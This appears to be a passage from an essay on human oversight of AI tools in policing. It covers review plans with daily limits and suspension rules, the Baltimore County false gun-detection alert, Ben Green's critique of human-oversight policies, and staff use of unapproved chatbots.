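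The College of Policing reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council has asked every force to have an AI lead. It suggests that forces keep a central register of the AI they use and consider requiring suppliers to declare any AI in their products. These steps would help with software like the new licensing system, where an update could add an AI function without anyone thinking of it as an AI purchase.

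### A review plan before purchase

A force should write its review plan before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another product or buy none. If it waits, it may find that the software can't cap daily volume or keep first drafts. The College of Policing warns that the more ready-made a tool is, the less a force can modify it to reduce risks.

This plan is for the three reviewers in the earlier capacity example. All the figures are illustrative.

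| Item | What the plan sets |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Summaries of long police histories, with links to the sources; no suitability scores or refusal letters |
| Time per check | 20 minutes, based on timing staff with real files |
| Staffing | Three named reviewers, each with six hours a day for checking |
| Normal daily volume | 42 real summaries and three with seeded errors, which takes 15 of the 18 hours |
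| Largest daily volume | 51 real summaries and three seeded ones, or 34 and two if a reviewer is away |
| Detection target | 85% of seeded errors, with omissions reported separately |
| Audit | Ten signed-off summaries a week, rechecked by someone outside the unit |

The limits need consequences. The software should stop accepting files when the unit reaches its largest daily volume, so that a manager doesn't have to refuse each colleague in turn. The tool owner should suspend the tool if any of these things happens:

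- a summary has waited more than two working days for a check
- reviewers find 44 or fewer of the month's 60 seeded errors
- an audit finds a material error that has already influenced a decision
- the supplier changes the model and the force hasn't retested it on closed cases.

The limit of 44 allows for bad luck. If the unit's true detection rate is 85%, it should find about 51 of the 60, and it has only a 1.4% chance of finding 44 or fewer, which would mean a false alarm about once in six years. If the true rate has fallen to 65%, the unit will find 44 or fewer in more than nine months out of ten. A rule that suspended the tool whenever the monthly score fell below 85% would suspend it in nearly half of all months even if the true rate were still 85%, and managers would soon ignore the rule.

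The plan should account from the start for the extra work that suspending the tool would create. If the tool saves officers 40 minutes per summary, stopping it adds 28 hours of work a day. It also frees 15 hours of reviewers' time, leaving a gap of 13 hours. The plan should specify who will cover those hours or which work will wait, because otherwise the manager will have a strong reason to keep a faulty tool running. Before restarting the tool, its owner should find the cause of the fault and recheck similar outputs that staff have already used.

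CENTRIC requires a human or automatic means of stopping any AI that affects the public, and evidence that a force can produce if someone challenges it. The College suggests scoring risks so that forces can set consistent thresholds. The plan is compatible with both and adds the figures at which someone has to act.

PoliceAI could make such plans routine. Police Professional reports that the centre, hosted by the College of Policing, formally launched on 10 June 2026 with £75 million over three years and a promise to get AI to all 43 forces. Its public register would be far more useful if each entry included the daily limit, the time per check and the measured detection rate. The Northumbria researchers also want independent national evaluation of tools beyond facial recognition. Independence matters because a centre charged with spreading AI may be reluctant to report that a popular tool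 isn't working.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A correct review helps only if its result reaches the people who act. On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, responded after an AI alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School. They pointed guns at him and handcuffed him, even though school safety staff had already cancelled the alert.

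The schools use a system called Omnilert, which searches camera images for guns. Safety staff in the central office decide whether to validate an alert, which means calling the police, or cancel it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issued the alert.
- 7:05–7:06 p.m.: Two school safety managers and an official from the county police department reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
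- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon.

The reviewers reached the right answer in about two minutes. The state's Inspector General for Education investigated what went wrong afterwards. The Baltimore Banner reports that 15 people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image, which investigators found could cause someone to miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the message only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

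According to the inspector general's report, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. The school system said it had trained principals in person but gave investigators no attendance records. The report recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive alerts, move everyone to the same app and hold training twice a year. It also found that the schools lose control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking*. The report found no evidence of racial bias in the software. Allen's grandfather disputes that and questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

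More training would help, but the design was also at fault. The system sent an unreviewed alert to people who had no part in reviewing it, then relied on them to notice a second message. It would be safer to hold back the wider notification until the reviewers have decided, but for no more than two minutes in case the gun is real. A cancellation should also change the original alert, so that anyone who opens the link sees "cancelled" across the picture. Before officers set off, the dispatcher should ask the review desk for the alert's current status.

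If a detective has already received a face match by email when an examiner rejects it, the rejection has to reach the detective and anyone he forwarded it to. The review plan should therefore state who receives unchecked outputs, ideally only the reviewer, and how the reviewer withdraws an output she has rejected.

Students sued on 17 November 2026. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) lists Omnilert, the schools and the county among the defendants. The complaint alleges that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for* (Griffith, 2026). There was a protocol for cancelling false alerts, and staff followed it. But it allowed an armed response 17 minutes after the cancellation, so it may not have been good enough.

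### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on condition that people oversee them.
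2. People mostly can't provide the oversight that these policies expect.
3. The policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable without making them safe.
4. When a tool fails, the blame moves from the agencies and companies that chose and built it to the staff who were supposed to catch its mistakes.

Green concludes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to approve it.

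Police policy fits his description of governments fairly well, since "a human makes the decision" is a central safeguard in the College's guidance. As further safeguards, forces have to assess the data protection risks and people can challenge some decisions in court, but police usually mention the human check first when someone asks whether a tool is safe.

His claim about people's abilities is partly right. Most participants in the radiology and face-matching experiments did badly when the machine was wrong, but fingerprint examiners and people given the relevant paragraphs did much better. Performance depends on the task and the design, so the claim doesn't justify ruling out every tool. It is most convincing for risk scores, where the reviewer has no original to compare with the output.

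Staff make mistakes without AI too, so AI with imperfect oversight could still be an improvement. But a force has no evidence of this unless it has compared staff working with and without AI on closed cases. Without that comparison, it is using the reviewer's presence as a substitute for evidence, which is what Green objects to.

A review plan answers Green's charge that human review legitimises bad tools if the force publishes its detection rate and suspends the tool when the rate falls. A plan that nobody follows would make things worse, because it would look even more reassuring than a bare promise of human review. West Midlands Police already had a policy on Copilot when a false result reached its commanders. Green's argument is therefore a good reason to require evidence before deployment, but it doesn't show that human review can never work.

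One reply to the concern about blame is that somebody has to be responsible, and an algorithm can't be. Cardoso argues that both decisions and liability must rest with a human. Green could agree but still ask which human that should be. The reviewer is the easiest person to blame because her signature is on the output, but she probably didn't choose the tool, the deadline or the number of cases.

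The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Air France flight 447 crash.

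The Kenwood principal only partly fits the idea. School officials said that Omnilert had worked as intended and that the principal hadn't known about the cancellation, which attributed the failure to one person. The inspector general spread responsibility much more widely, with findings about the phone display, the number of recipients and the missing training records. But the principal had some control and could have kept trying to reach the safety office before reporting the alert.

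A force can protect reviewers from unfair blame by recording the conditions of each check. If an error gets through, investigators should be able to see how many outputs the reviewer had that day, whether she could open the sources and whether a supervisor had overruled her. If the unit was over its daily limit, whoever allowed that should be the first to answer for the error. A reviewer who had 20 minutes and access to the recording should still be accountable if she opened neither the recording nor the draft.

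### Chatbots that nobody approved

A review plan can't cover a tool that the force doesn't know its staff are using. In *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, Handlogten (2026), a retired American public safety lieutenant, gives the example of staff using a free chatbot on a personal phone to tidy up a report or summarise a case file. He searched for US rules on this specific to policing and found them only at individual agencies. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice information mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about malware. Washington State Patrol bars unauthorised AI applications on its devices, and Illinois State Police bars its staff from putting criminal justice or personal information into public AI systems.

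These bans are sensible because victims' details should not be entered into a public chatbot. But banning chatbots on force devices doesn't stop people from using them on their own phones, and the West Midlands case involved unauthorised use of Copilot. An officer with a long file and no approved tool has an obvious reason to use an unapproved one. Offering a safe tool for ordinary drafting would probably prevent more misuse than another warning email.

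The form for each intelligence report or case summary could ask whether AI helped to write it and which tool was used. This takes a few seconds to answer, but some people will lie, especially if admitting to AI use means a two-day wait for a check. A better protection is to require a source for every important claim, whether a person or AI wrote it. A report that mentioned an invented football match would then fail the check even if its author hadn't disclosed using a chatbot, because the match would have no source.

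When someone admits to using an unapproved tool, the force should first find out where the output went and correct it. Punishing every admission would encourage staff to hide future use, but deliberately slanting evidence deserves an investigation regardless of the tool.

### Whether the rules should bind

Cardoso reports that the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in June 2026 that forces shouldn't have to wait for legislation every time they want to use a new technology. He pointed out that criminals face no such constraints.

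Cardoso, writing for the campaign group Liberty, wants one overarching law, since she accepts that a new law for every tool would be impractical. She also wants rules for procurement, a regulator with real power and conditions on government funding for police technology. Police chiefs signed a voluntary covenant on AI in 2023, but she says they have yet to keep its promises. Her best evidence comes from the Avon and Somerset force, which said it had an ethics group to review its AI systems. A records request in 2023 showed that the group had never met, because "no model has been produced for which potential ethical issues have been identified". The group's review therefore depended on someone else identifying a potential problem first.

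Suppliers to police in England and Wales seem to have no clear public position. Their interests are probably mixed. One national standard would be easier to meet than 43 different contracts, but a duty to publish detection rates would expose tools whose errors people can't find. The Maryland lawsuit may also make suppliers more interested in how customers handle alerts, because Omnilert is a defendant even though the customer's staff had correctly cancelled its alert.

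Rowley and Cardoso may disagree less than they appear to. Parliament could require every force to set and publish a daily limit, a detection target and a suspension rule for any AI tool that informs decisions about people. It could also give a regulator the power to stop a tool that breaches them. Forces could then adopt new tools without waiting for new laws. The figures would differ between tools, and the regulator would need enough staff to check them.
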